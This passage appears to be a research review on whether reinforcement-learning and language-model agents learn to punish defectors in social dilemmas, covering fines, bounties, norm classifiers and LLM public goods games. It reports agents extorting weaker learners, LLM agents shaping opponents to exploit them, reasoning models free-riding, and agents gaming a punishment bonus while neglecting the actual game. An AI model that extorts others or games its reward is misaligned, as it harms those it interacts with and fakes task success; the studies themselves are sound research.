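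COALA-PG also accounts for the fact that most learners update their policies on a batch of episodes at once. Suppose that imposing a fine lowers the punisher's reward by 1 immediately and would raise it by 1.9 later if the target learned from that episode alone. If the target averages over 32 parallel episodes, the fine changes its policy only 1/32 as much, which raises the punisher's later reward by about 0.06 in each of the 32 games. A punisher that counts only its reward in the game where it imposed the fine gets −1 + 0.06 = −0.94, so it learns to stop fining. COALA-PG divides the immediate loss by 32 and averages the later gain over all 32 games, which gives the correct, positive total of −0.03 + 0.06 = 0.03.

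In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to extort ordinary learners. They induced their opponents to cooperate early in the series and exploited them towards the end. Defection was the only sanction available, so the extorters were penalising opponents to change their behaviour, but they did it for their own benefit and not to uphold a fair rule.

Two extorters that met each other learned to cooperate. A group trained from the start with only learning-aware agents kept defecting, but cooperation emerged when the group also included ordinary learners. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the ordinary learners show that behaviour can be changed, and the other learning-aware agents make extortion unprofitable.

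The next experiment used a small two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares. An agent can zap the other from up to two squares away, with a 90% chance of success. The target freezes for five steps and can't harvest or clean. Zapping takes up a step but has no other penalty for the zapper.

Against ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents got their opponents to do most of the cleaning and to zap less. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by other methods. When learning-aware agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less as training went on.

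The agents zapped less, although a simple reading of the prediction is that they should have zapped more. A threat that works rarely has to be carried out, as in the 50-round experiments with people, so the fall in zapping is consistent with successful deterrence. It is equally consistent with a truce, because agents have reason to zap each other even when nobody has neglected the river. A shot takes one step to fire and removes a competitor for 4.5 steps on average. Meulemans and colleagues do not report whether agents zapped those that had stopped cleaning, and they did not train the same agents without the zap. Either would help to distinguish deterrence from a truce.

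Looking further ahead can make learning agents cooperate less. An older algorithm, LOLA, predicts how an agent's behaviour will affect its opponent's next updates. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma if each looked a few updates ahead. When they looked much further ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, giving LOLA agents the same option to fine as their ordinary learners. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents partly learned to leave each other's coins alone, while ordinary learners kept taking them. LOLA agents also did better than ordinary learners in a game where four agents share the benefit of clearing snow. In a stag hunt, which needs two hunters working together, LOLA agents still hunted hares alone. In the foraging game, they kept picking berries that damaged the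 supply for everyone.

Two successes out of four are modest support for the diagnosis. LOLA can produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma without any fines, so its advantage in the Coin Game may have little to do with punishment. Running LOLA without the option to fine, or counting the fines it imposed, would show whether punishment mattered.

Other recent work on shaping opponents leaves out punishment as a separate action. Lee and colleagues trained a system to discover its own learning rule, which after training uses only an agent's own experience. It came first on average across a tournament of five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and also when playing against copies of itself. However, training against copies rewarded both players with their average score, so their cooperation did not come from self-interest alone. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that language-model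 agents can shape opponents too. In one of its games, the shaping agent averaged 2.98 per step while its opponent averaged 1.01. Agents can evidently learn to influence others, but they use this ability to exploit weaker learners at least as readily as to discipline offenders.

### When the surroundings reward the punisher

An independent learner would also keep punishing if it brought an immediate gain. *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) studies this in an evolutionary model with two populations. One population plays a public goods game. Each member of the other oversees one player and decides in advance whether to punish it if it defects. Punishing reduces an overseer's payoff by α. Each overseer also receives a payoff from the environment, which depends on whether the overseer is a punisher and whether its player cooperates.

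Let δ_C be the extra payoff that a punisher gets from its surroundings when the player cooperates, and δ_D the extra payoff when the player defects. If a share x of players cooperate, punishers become more common whenever

x × δ_C + (1 − x) × (δ_D − α) > 0.

Cooperators become more common when the expected fine exceeds what a player gains by defecting. In the token game, where defecting gains 12, a fine of 15 achieves this only if more than 80% of overseers punish. The populations of players and overseers influence each other, and the long-run outcome depends on the signs of the two payoffs.

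| δ_C | δ_D − α | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | All overseers punish and all players cooperate |
| Zero | Positive | All players cooperate, though some overseers may not punish |
| Positive | Negative | Full punishment and cooperation, or neither, depending on the start |
| Negative | Positive | Punishment and cooperation rise and fall in endless cycles |
| Negative | Negative | Punishment and cooperation both die out |

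The cycles arise because punishers lose their advantage when everyone cooperates. Their numbers then fall, defection returns, and punishing pays again.

Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback from the environment can sustain punishment by itself, but this holds in their model only because they assume that the environment gives punishers a large enough payoff. The model does not explain where δ_C and δ_D come from, and its agents don't learn from experience. It also leaves out antisocial punishment, which Wang and colleagues name as a possible threat to their result.

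Experiments with learning agents support this. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), each fine went to the agent that imposed it, so a successful penalty was immediately profitable. Independent Q-learners with this option reached full cooperation in a two-player prisoner's dilemma after about 500 steps, although they could not anticipate how a penalty would change the other agent's learning.

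## Giving agents a reason to punish offenders, from 2020 to 2026

Selfish learners give up fining offenders because the benefits are delayed, but designers can address this by rewarding punishers immediately. In several experiments since 2020, punishers took reward from offenders, received it from outside the game, or earned an internal bonus for punishing the same behavior as the rest of the group.

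### A bounty on marked offenders

In the game from *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, eight agents forage for 1,000 steps among berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4, but one colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats is worth only 1. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it is very hard for it to learn which one was poisonous.

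Each agent has a beam. A hit takes 20 from the agent that fires and 35 from the target. The researchers trained separate populations on three versions of the game:

- In the first, there are no rules about what to eat.
- In the second, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. The eater changes colour in the view of the other agents, though not in its own, and whoever hits it collects 35. The punisher gains 15 overall, the offender loses 35 and the mark disappears.
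- In the third, one harmless colour is taboo as well, with the same mark and the same bounty.

An agent gains 15 for hitting a marked target and loses 20 for hitting an unmarked one, so an agent that ignored the marks would gain from firing only if more than 57% of the agents it hit were marked. Hits on unmarked agents declined fastest in the version without taboos, where no hit earns a reward.

Hits on marked agents rose at first, as agents got better at finding and reaching offenders, then fell as agents ate fewer taboo berries. Agents had to learn to punish first, since an agent has no reason to avoid taboo berries until others punish often enough. A berry is worth 4 and a hit takes away 35, so eating a taboo berry loses reward on average once the chance of a hit exceeds about 11%. With plenty of other berries nearby, an even smaller chance is enough to make avoiding it worthwhile.

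Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. The punishment helped because it usually came long before the poison took effect. An agent could therefore benefit from the rule without discovering what the berry does. The study compares this with a custom among some Latin American groups of adding ash to maize as it cooks. The ash helps prevent pellagra, a vitamin deficiency that can be fatal, although people who follow the custom generally can't explain why they do it.

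The bounty also removes the usual reason to leave punishment to others. A bystander that doesn't punish loses the chance to earn 15, and because a hit erases the mark, agents have to compete to be the first to punish. But a punisher earns more when its neighbours keep breaking the rule. Punishment declined because offenders learned to avoid it, even though punishers lost income as a result.

Punishment lowers the group's total reward even when the punisher is rewarded for it. Hitting a marked offender transfers 35 from the offender to the punisher and lowers the group's total by 20, while hitting an unmarked agent lowers the total by 55.

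Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that this game is not a social dilemma. Berries are plentiful, and an agent that avoids poison benefits itself. The experiment therefore shows that a bounty can teach agents to enforce and obey a rule, but not that it can make them give up something for the group.

### Pointless rules as practice for enforcers

Populations with an additional taboo on a harmless berry were better at avoiding poison throughout training than those with only the useful taboo, even though the extra rule put good food off limits and led to fines that protected nobody. Offences and punishment were more frequent at first, but both then fell faster and ended lower, despite twice as many colours being taboo.

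The study's explanation is that offences against the pointless rule give agents more practice at punishing, which requires them to recognise the mark, approach their target and aim. They can then use these skills to enforce the useful rule. The extra taboo also seemed to keep punishment accurate for longer. Some populations with a single taboo learned to hit only marked agents but later relapsed into hitting many unmarked ones, while no population with two taboos relapsed in this way.

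The effect on the group's total reward was more limited. When the researchers divided training into ten equal parts, populations with two taboos earned clearly more in the third and fourth, but the advantage did not last to the end. In the later journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) state more simply that the extra taboo improves overall returns.

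If practice is the reason, the extra rule should help more in crowded games, where agents see more offences. It should also help more when the poison is harder to identify, because the taboo then saves agents more trouble. The results tended in this direction but were uneven. In games with six to ten players, the benefit was largest with eight. Eight was also the standard setting, and the researchers had used its results to decide which part of training to compare, so the peak may partly reflect that choice.

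### How much payment it takes

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested more directly how much it matters to reward agents for punishing. In their main experiments, five agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for ten rounds per episode. After each round, depending on the population, agents can punish their own partner (direct punishment), a member of another pair (third-party punishment), or either. Punishing takes 10 from the punisher's reward and 3 from the target's. An agent that punishes a defector then gets back 7 or 12, depending on the version of the experiment.

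| Action | Punisher | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Punish a defector and get 7 back | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punish a defector and get 12 back | +2 | −3 | −1 |

In the berry game, the offender's loss covers the whole bounty. Here the target loses only 3, so most of the bounty has to come from outside the game.

When punishers got 7 back, no population learned to punish and all of them ended in defection, whereas all of them learned to cooperate when punishers got 12 back. The versions differed only in this payment, so the result is strong evidence that these learners punish when it brings an immediate profit and don't otherwise.

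It also counts against the popular alternative that punishers might benefit from a good reputation. Every agent had a public score that rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. Punishing a defector added 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3. In half the populations, agents could use these scores to choose their partners, so a good score could bring an agent more games, but this was not enough to make up for a loss of 3. One likely reason is that any benefit came late, since agents chose partners only once every ten rounds and first had to learn which scores to look for.

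In the profitable version, an agent gains 2 by punishing a defector and loses 10 by punishing a cooperator, so an agent that punished indiscriminately would break even only if 83% of its targets were defectors. Under direct punishment, agents targeted punishment poorly early in training, so they had little reason to cooperate, and defection remained common for about 350 of the 2,000 episodes. Once agents had learned to target defectors, cooperation spread quickly, though about a tenth of agents still defected at the end.

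Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together led to the most. But populations with direct punishment alone earned more total reward than those with third-party punishment. Populations with both earned the least, because every game gave agents two chances to punish somebody wrongly. The share of cooperative moves is therefore a poor measure of how well a system of punishment serves the group.

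Dasgupta and Musolesi also tried letting agents see the reputation scores when deciding whether to punish, but defection took over under both kinds of punishment. Agents did better when they could see only the moves from the game they were judging.

### A fine that becomes a bet

Agents also give up no reward to punish in the games of Schmid and colleagues, where the punisher keeps the fine. An agent chooses its own move and can name a move to penalise. It collects the fine if the agent it is matched with makes that move, and loses nothing if it names the wrong one. The fine transfers reward from one agent to the other, so the group loses nothing.

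In their two-player prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1.5 and its partner gets −0.5. The fine that worked best was 2. If both agents defect and name defection, the fines cancel and each ends with 0. An agent that switches to cooperation while still naming defection gets −0.5 from the game and the fine of 2 from its partner, for a total of 1.5, so it gains immediately. Once both have switched, each earns 1.

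However, at that point an agent can do better by naming cooperation. It then earns 1 + 2 = 3, while its partner falls to −1. The rule rewards a correct guess about the other agent's move, whether or not that move does any harm. In their analysis, Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium for this game. They suggest that the agents may settle on cooperation because their random exploration declines until it has almost stopped.

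The same weakness appears in their larger public goods games, which paired agents at random for the fines. Cooperation exceeded 90% in groups of 32, 64 and 128. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, the group settled into roughly these roles:

| Own move | Move it penalises | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Defection | 50 |
| Cooperate | Cooperation | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperation | 4 |

Because agents are paired at random, it is possible to work out who is fined. On an average step, the 14 agents that penalise cooperation collect about 13 fines, while the 50 that penalise defection collect about three. Most fines fall on cooperators, but defection is still a bad choice because a defector has about a 79% chance of being fined on each step, compared with about 22% for a cooperator.

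The 50 agents that penalise defection could earn far more by penalising cooperation, since nearly all their partners cooperate. If they all switched, nothing would deter defectors. Agents that kept exploring would probably discover that penalising cooperation earns more, so the high level of cooperation may depend on when learning stops.

### Learning what the group punishes

In the berry game and in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, the designers decide in advance what counts as an offence. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model, described in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), lets agents work this out from one another's behaviour.

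Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it zapped the other. Each agent uses everybody's records to train its own classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would show disapproval by zapping somebody in a given scene. An agent then receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty, normally twice as large, for zapping when it doesn't. An agent that doesn't zap receives neither. The bonus is internal to the agent, and the researchers left it out when they measured the group's reward.

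This design can amplify a small difference in how often agents zap different neighbours. In training, the classifier gives the same total weight to scenes where agents zapped as to scenes where they didn't. It therefore learns which scenes are more typical of zapping, even if zapping is rare in all of them. Suppose agents meet equal numbers of grey and red neighbours and zap 3% of the grey ones and 1% of the red ones. Grey neighbours then make up 75% of those zapped but only about 49% of those not zapped. The classifier would rate a grey neighbour at about 0.6 and a red one at about 0.33. Since a rating of 0.5 or more counts as disapproval, agents earn a bonus for zapping grey neighbours and a penalty for zapping red ones. This makes them favour grey targets even more, which strengthens the pattern in the records.

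Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games where agents have to work and agree on what to work on. One was a version of Allelopathic Harvest, where berries ripen faster when more of the map has the same colour. Half of its 16 agents prefer red berries, half prefer green and none prefer blue. The other was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, where apples grow only if agents remove more of one kind than the other. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest planting or cleaning work and can turn grey when it eats, so others can usually see who has been free-riding. Both games used the Melting Pot beam that freezes a target on the first hit and fines it on the second.

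Groups with the classifier agreed more often on one colour of berry or one kind of waste, and they earned more than ordinary learners even after subtracting the fines. They zapped about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the improvement must have come from how they used the zaps. In the berry game, the classifier led agents to zap free-riders, and agents planting the second most common colour, more than agents planting the most common one.

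In the earlier version of Allelopathic Harvest, groups agreed on a colour more thoroughly when agents had no beam. The two versions differ in several ways, but their results suggest that a beam can hinder agreement when agents use it mainly to compete, and can help when they have a reason to aim it at the same behaviour.

The design does not favour good rules over bad ones. If agents plant a lot of blue early on and zap free-riders, the classifier learns to label planting blue as approved, and the group can settle on a colour that none of its members prefer. This happened in some runs, and results varied widely between runs. Vinitsky and colleagues regard this as realistic, since human groups also keep harmful norms, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants the agents to be useful.

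Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with shared records of zaps. The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can learn to label grey agents as disapproved of, but it would miss an offence that left no visible trace.

### When there is too little left to punish

Successful punishment removes the offences from which agents learn to punish, so Vinitsky and colleagues froze each classifier after 50 million training steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in a test with the Cleanup game, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell.

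They offer two possible explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill as it trains on new data. Once agents stop free-riding, the records contain few examples of it. The classifier then stops associating free-riding with punishment, and free-riding can return. The other explanation is that free-riding disappeared before agents had stopped zapping at random. Most of the remaining zaps then hit cooperators, so the classifier learned to classify cooperation as disapproved behavior. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right.

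Freezing the classifier preserves the rule, even if the rule is bad. If conditions changed and the group needed a different rule, the classifier could not learn it.

Dasgupta and Musolesi found a similar problem under third-party punishment. Early on, these agents punished defectors more accurately than agents under direct punishment did, and cooperation spread sooner, but they never stopped punishing cooperators. The suggested reason is that defectors became rare before every agent had learned that punishment benefited them only when it targeted defectors. Under direct punishment, defection lasted longer, which did more damage but gave agents more practice.

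A pointless rule can supply the missing practice at punishing, because agents can break it without hurting anybody. But the practice lasts only while they keep breaking the rule, and in the berry game they eventually ate fewer taboo berries of both kinds. The game also leaves out the harder part of the problem, which is remembering what the offence was, because its marks always show who has broken a rule. Agents without practice may still get worse at aiming.

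### Does paying for punishment assume the answer?

Tang and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that punishing brings the punisher a reward. The objection has force because the original puzzle was why a selfish agent would give up reward to punish somebody, and in these designs it no longer has to. Reinforcement learning agents learn to do what earns reward, so they unsurprisingly learn to punish when punishing earns it. Dasgupta and Musolesi's comparison supports the objection, since agents stopped punishing when the same act left them with a small loss.

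However, the designs don't all make the same assumptions. The last row of this table describes Tang and colleagues' own method, in which agents give up some of their own reward to punish.

| Design | Punisher's immediate result | What pays the punisher | What defines an offence | Who decides to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked berry-eaters | Gains 15 | The offender's loss | The rules of the game | The agent |
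| Prisoner's dilemma with partial or full repayment | Loses 3 or gains 2 | Mostly the game | The rules of the game | The agent |
| Fine on a named move | Gains the whole fine | The target's loss | Nothing, since the agent can name any move | The agent |
| Classifier Norm Model | Gains a bonus | The agent's own reward function | What the group has zapped before | The agent |
| Adaptive punishment | Loses as much as the target | Nothing | A network trained to spot harm to the agent | A formula |

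One reply is that societies have often rewarded people for enforcing rules. Dasgupta and Musolesi mention legal systems where a central body defined offences but private individuals enforced the law and could take an offender's property. The berry study cites medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and volunteers enforced them. Rewarding punishment is therefore realistic in a society that has such institutions, though the experiments don't explain how the institutions arise.

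Rewarding agents for punishing offenders still leaves them most of the task to learn. An agent in the berry game must work out what the mark means, how to catch an offender and which berries to avoid, using only its own rewards and a small picture of the map. The Classifier Norm Model assumes even less about the rule, because its bonus doesn't specify what counts as an offence. These experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to punish accurately once they have a motive, but they can't show that the motive would develop without help.

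Rewarding agents for punishing can also lead them to pursue the reward for its own sake. Tang and colleagues tested a norm-following method in the Coin Game, where an agent should leave coins of its partner's colour alone. Both agents ended up punishing every action, which got them the bonus for agreeing with each other, and they never learned to collect coins. Tang and colleagues credit this method to later work by Yaman and colleagues, so the result may not apply to the version with frozen classifiers.

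This could happen because a bonus for punishing with the group is easiest to earn when the group disapproves of everything, and the bonus doesn't depend on whether anybody collects coins. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent had to get within range of a target and wait between shots, which limited how much it could earn this way. Tang and colleagues report a similar problem in their snow-clearing, stag-hunt and foraging games, where agents using Schmid and colleagues' method neglected the game and collected less reward from it than ordinary learners did.

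### Punishment by formula

Tang and colleagues' alternative, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, does not reward punishers. Each agent has a network that rates how much each of a neighbour's possible actions would hurt the agent, and gives each action a probability. An action counts as defection if its probability is greater than one divided by the number of possible actions.

Suppose a neighbour has four possible actions, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first two exceed an equal share of 0.25, so they count as defection. The first is the most harmful and receives the full fine, while the second receives 0.3/0.5, or 60% of it. In a modified public goods game, agents received the full fine for contributing nothing, and 79% and 70% of it for two small contributions.

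The adaptive part controls how often an agent punishes. The method divides time into windows and checks whether the neighbour's offences became less frequent from one window to the next. If offences are still common and have not become less frequent, the punishment in that window counts as a failure. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of past windows in which punishment failed, so an agent whose punishment failed in four of ten windows would punish 60% of new offences.

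To test whether this matters, Tang and colleagues fixed the probability at 1, so that agents punished every offence. The table shows the group's reward from each game, not counting fines.

| Game | Adaptive probability | Always punish |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.63 | 24.62 |
| Snow clearing | 119.62 | 119.46 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439.28 | 438.76 |

The differences are all below 0.2%. The totals would not show any reward that agents saved by punishing less, but Tang and colleagues report that there was little to save. Agents trained together soon learned to avoid fines, so even an agent that punished every offence rarely had to punish. The adaptive part made a difference against opponents that followed a fixed script, which an agent without it kept punishing to no effect.

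The method therefore works in these games mainly because its targeting is accurate, as the earlier test with an untrained network also suggests. But it defines offences narrowly, since each network learns only what harms a single agent. In the Coin Game this matches what harms the group, because the only way to hurt a partner is to take its coins. In other games, the network might also classify fair competition as defection.

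A simple public goods game shows what the method assumes about punishers. Five agents can each contribute 1 to a pot that is tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor δ, contributing is the better choice when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. The loss from punishing others does not appear in this condition because an agent bears it whether or not it contributes.

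In simulations, groups facing a fine of 0.3 cooperated fully even when the punisher lost 1.4 by imposing it, almost five times what the target lost. An agent free to stop punishing would have had a strong immediate reason to stop, but the formula imposed the fines automatically. The agents learned only how to act in the game, including how to avoid fines. The results are therefore good evidence that well-aimed punishment changes how learners behave, but they do not show whether learners would choose to punish.

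Tang and colleagues tested agents that decided for themselves whom to punish. They gave each agent a second network for this decision and trained both networks to maximise the group's reward from the game. These agents had no selfish reason to leave punishment to others, yet they did not learn to punish effectively in any of the four games. The sacrifice involved in punishing is therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle. Even agents that share a goal may not learn to punish if the benefits depend on what others learn later.

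## Language-model agents offered the option to punish

Unlike the grid-world agents, which start out firing at random, a language-model agent starts a game with tendencies it learned in training. Its developer has trained it to predict human-written text, and usually also to follow instructions and avoid harm. During the game, it reads the rules and the results so far, then replies with a move. Its network doesn't change, so a mistake in one round affects the next only through the text the agent reads.

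A language-model agent may never punish because of a disposition from its earlier training, such as a reluctance to do harm, rather than because it has learned that punishing isn't worthwhile. The agents of 2017, by contrast, learned from the game itself not to use the time-out beam. Prior training can also help punishment work. Like the students in Zurich, a language-model agent can read that others may fine it and contribute before anyone fines it.

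### A donor game over ten generations

In a donor game, one player can give up some of its resources, and its partner receives twice that amount. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play 12 rounds, taking turns to give and receive and never meeting the same partner twice. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in its last turn as donor. After each game the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, so strategies could evolve over ten generations without any change to the underlying model.

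Vallinder and Hughes tested three models that are now long out of date: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Only the Claude agents became richer from generation to generation. The researchers then let donors spend any amount to take twice as much from the recipient. With this option, the Claude agents ended up even richer, the Gemini agents much poorer, and the GPT-4o agents about the same.

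The Claude agents gained the most from the option but punished in only 0.06% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 14.29% for Gemini. Each generation played the game twice, for about 7,200 encounters over five runs, so the Claude agents punished about four times in total. If punishment helped them, it must have worked mainly as a threat. The instructions reminded agents that others might punish them too, and this reminder alone may have made them more generous. Results varied widely between the five runs, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

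Donors could also respond to a miser by withholding donations. A donor with 50 units keeps all 50 if it gives nothing, but only 40 if it spends 10 to take 20 from the recipient. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation set lower donations for recipients that had given away less than 24% in their last turn. In Dreber and colleagues' experiment with people, successful players likewise responded to defection by defecting rather than by using costly punishment.

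### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and contributed up to 20 tokens to its pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members split it. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave the target one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

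The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The last column below is derived from the study's payoffs and does not appear in the study itself. An agent earns 40 tokens if nobody contributes or punishes, and each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroys four. The difference between agents' expected earnings, given their contributions, and their actual earnings therefore shows roughly how much they punished.

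| Model | Rounds in the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Tokens spent on punishment, per agent and round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
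| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 2.6 |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished. Llama agents contributed as much as people and joined the group with sanctions just as readily, but they relied almost entirely on rewards.

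Reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones. The o1-mini agents mostly stayed out of the group with sanctions and contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. One wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff where nobody could impose sanctions. The o3-mini agents, also reasoning models, did punish, and they punished and contributed more at each higher setting for reasoning effort. At the highest setting, they lost so much to punishment that they earned less than if nobody had contributed. That setting and o1-preview had only one run each.

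The threat of punishment probably did not sustain Llama's contributions. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the damage of punishment from three tokens to one, Llama agents still contributed 18.8 tokens on average, though this was also a single run.

The agents also had to explain their choices. Among the models that cooperated most, 31% of the explanations for rewards and punishments mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. Agents received new numbers every round, so a punished agent could not have identified its punisher in later rounds. The explanations may repeat what people commonly write about punishment rather than describe the game.

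### The human game at six model sizes

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeated the four-player token game with six versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of freely available models. The versions ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Groups played ten rounds, with or without a punishment stage in which each agent could assign up to ten points to each other member. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

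In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the punishment stage raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among language-model agents, it lowered them slightly at every model size.

| Parameters | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
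| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The agents contributed more than people to begin with, so they had less room to increase their contributions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest model contributed only 8 of its 20 tokens without punishment and no more with it.

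A positive number in the last column indicates antisocial punishment. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent that contributed ten tokens more than another received about six more units of punishment. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors.

The agents' antisocial punishment, unlike people's, does not seem to involve revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12 at every model size. At 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, agents already targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. At 7 billion, however, they targeted low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the whole game. Teo regards the findings on targeting as unsettled, partly because they also changed with the wording of the instructions.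 The program that read the agents' answers recorded zero points for any answer it could not interpret, so the agents probably punished more than the totals show.

If the numbers in the last column count punishment points, each token an agent contributed in the largest model's groups spared it about 0.75 tokens of punishment and lost it only 0.6. Contributing more would then have left an agent slightly better off, but the agents did not contribute more. This fits Teo's broader conclusion that these models settle on a level of cooperation suited to the general type of game and hardly adjust it as they play.

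Punishment may also have failed to raise contributions because the agents had not been told about it. The instructions Teo prints for the contribution decision do not mention that punishment will follow. If agents in the punishment condition received the same instructions, they could not have anticipated punishment as people did, and could have noticed it only through lower earnings. The comparison with people would then provide little evidence about whether a known threat deters these models.

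*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), a broader test, also found that the option to punish often failed to help. With that option, contributions in the last round fell in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible, in one case by 53% of the endowment.

### A fee, a deduction or a punishment

Teo also tested whether the name of the act matters. The main experiment called it a "deduction". Other groups could assign "fees", "points" or "punishment", which changed earnings in the same way.

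| Parameters | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

These are average contributions in the last round. Contributions were highest under the name "punishment" at three model sizes and lowest at the fourth, so the harsher word did not consistently discourage cooperation. But at 14 billion parameters, changing the name shifted contributions by almost five tokens, twice as much as adding the punishment stage did at any size. Teo measured how much agents contributed under each name, not how much they punished, so the test can't show whether a model is more willing to charge a fee than to punish.

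Other changes of wording do affect how often agents punish. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave agents 10 points each and showed them one player dividing 30 points with another. An agent could give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Three of the four models punished considerably more when first instructed to rate their emotional reaction to the division, and the increase was larger than in people.

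### Giving a wrongdoer nothing

Agents that seldom give up some of their own reward to punish an offender may still refuse to help one. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them divide points for ten rounds. Chen then added five scripted rounds to each agent's record, in which two named members of its own group targeted it. The agent could then divide ten points between one of these wrongdoers and an uninvolved member of the other group, or keep them. On 14 of 15 OpenAI models, the agent gave the wrongdoer about 0 points.

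This is withholding rather than costly punishment, because the agent can keep every point it doesn't give. The agents may not have been singling out the wrongdoer either, since with most models they also began to keep eight or nine of their ten points when dividing them between uninvolved players.

In a second, more informative scenario, the record showed a member of the agent's group cheating in a tournament. The cheater's share again fell to zero with 14 of the 15 models, but agents treated the rest of the group almost exactly as before. They could evidently identify the wrongdoer and respond to that individual alone. In some experiments, grid-world learners took hundreds of episodes to learn to target the right agent.

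Chen also let agents pay one point to disavow the cheater publicly. With 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% of agents paid. Disavowal takes nothing from the cheater, so it isn't costly punishment either, but it shows that most of these models will give up a point to express disapproval. Fewer agents paid if the rest of the group had already condemned the cheater (67% instead of 100% in one comparison). That resembles second-order free-riding, although the agents may have seen no need to repeat the message.

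### Why the same model punishes in one game and not in another

Agents may rarely punish because developers train models not to do harm. The preference for rewards in *Corrupted by Reasoning* fits this explanation, as do the results of *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), in which some agents had instructions to punish. When the model set the size of the punishment, it seems to have chosen amounts too small to deter defectors, who took over by the second round of imitation. Agents that write their own rules also seem to avoid costly peer punishment. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports that none proposed it in 30 trials.

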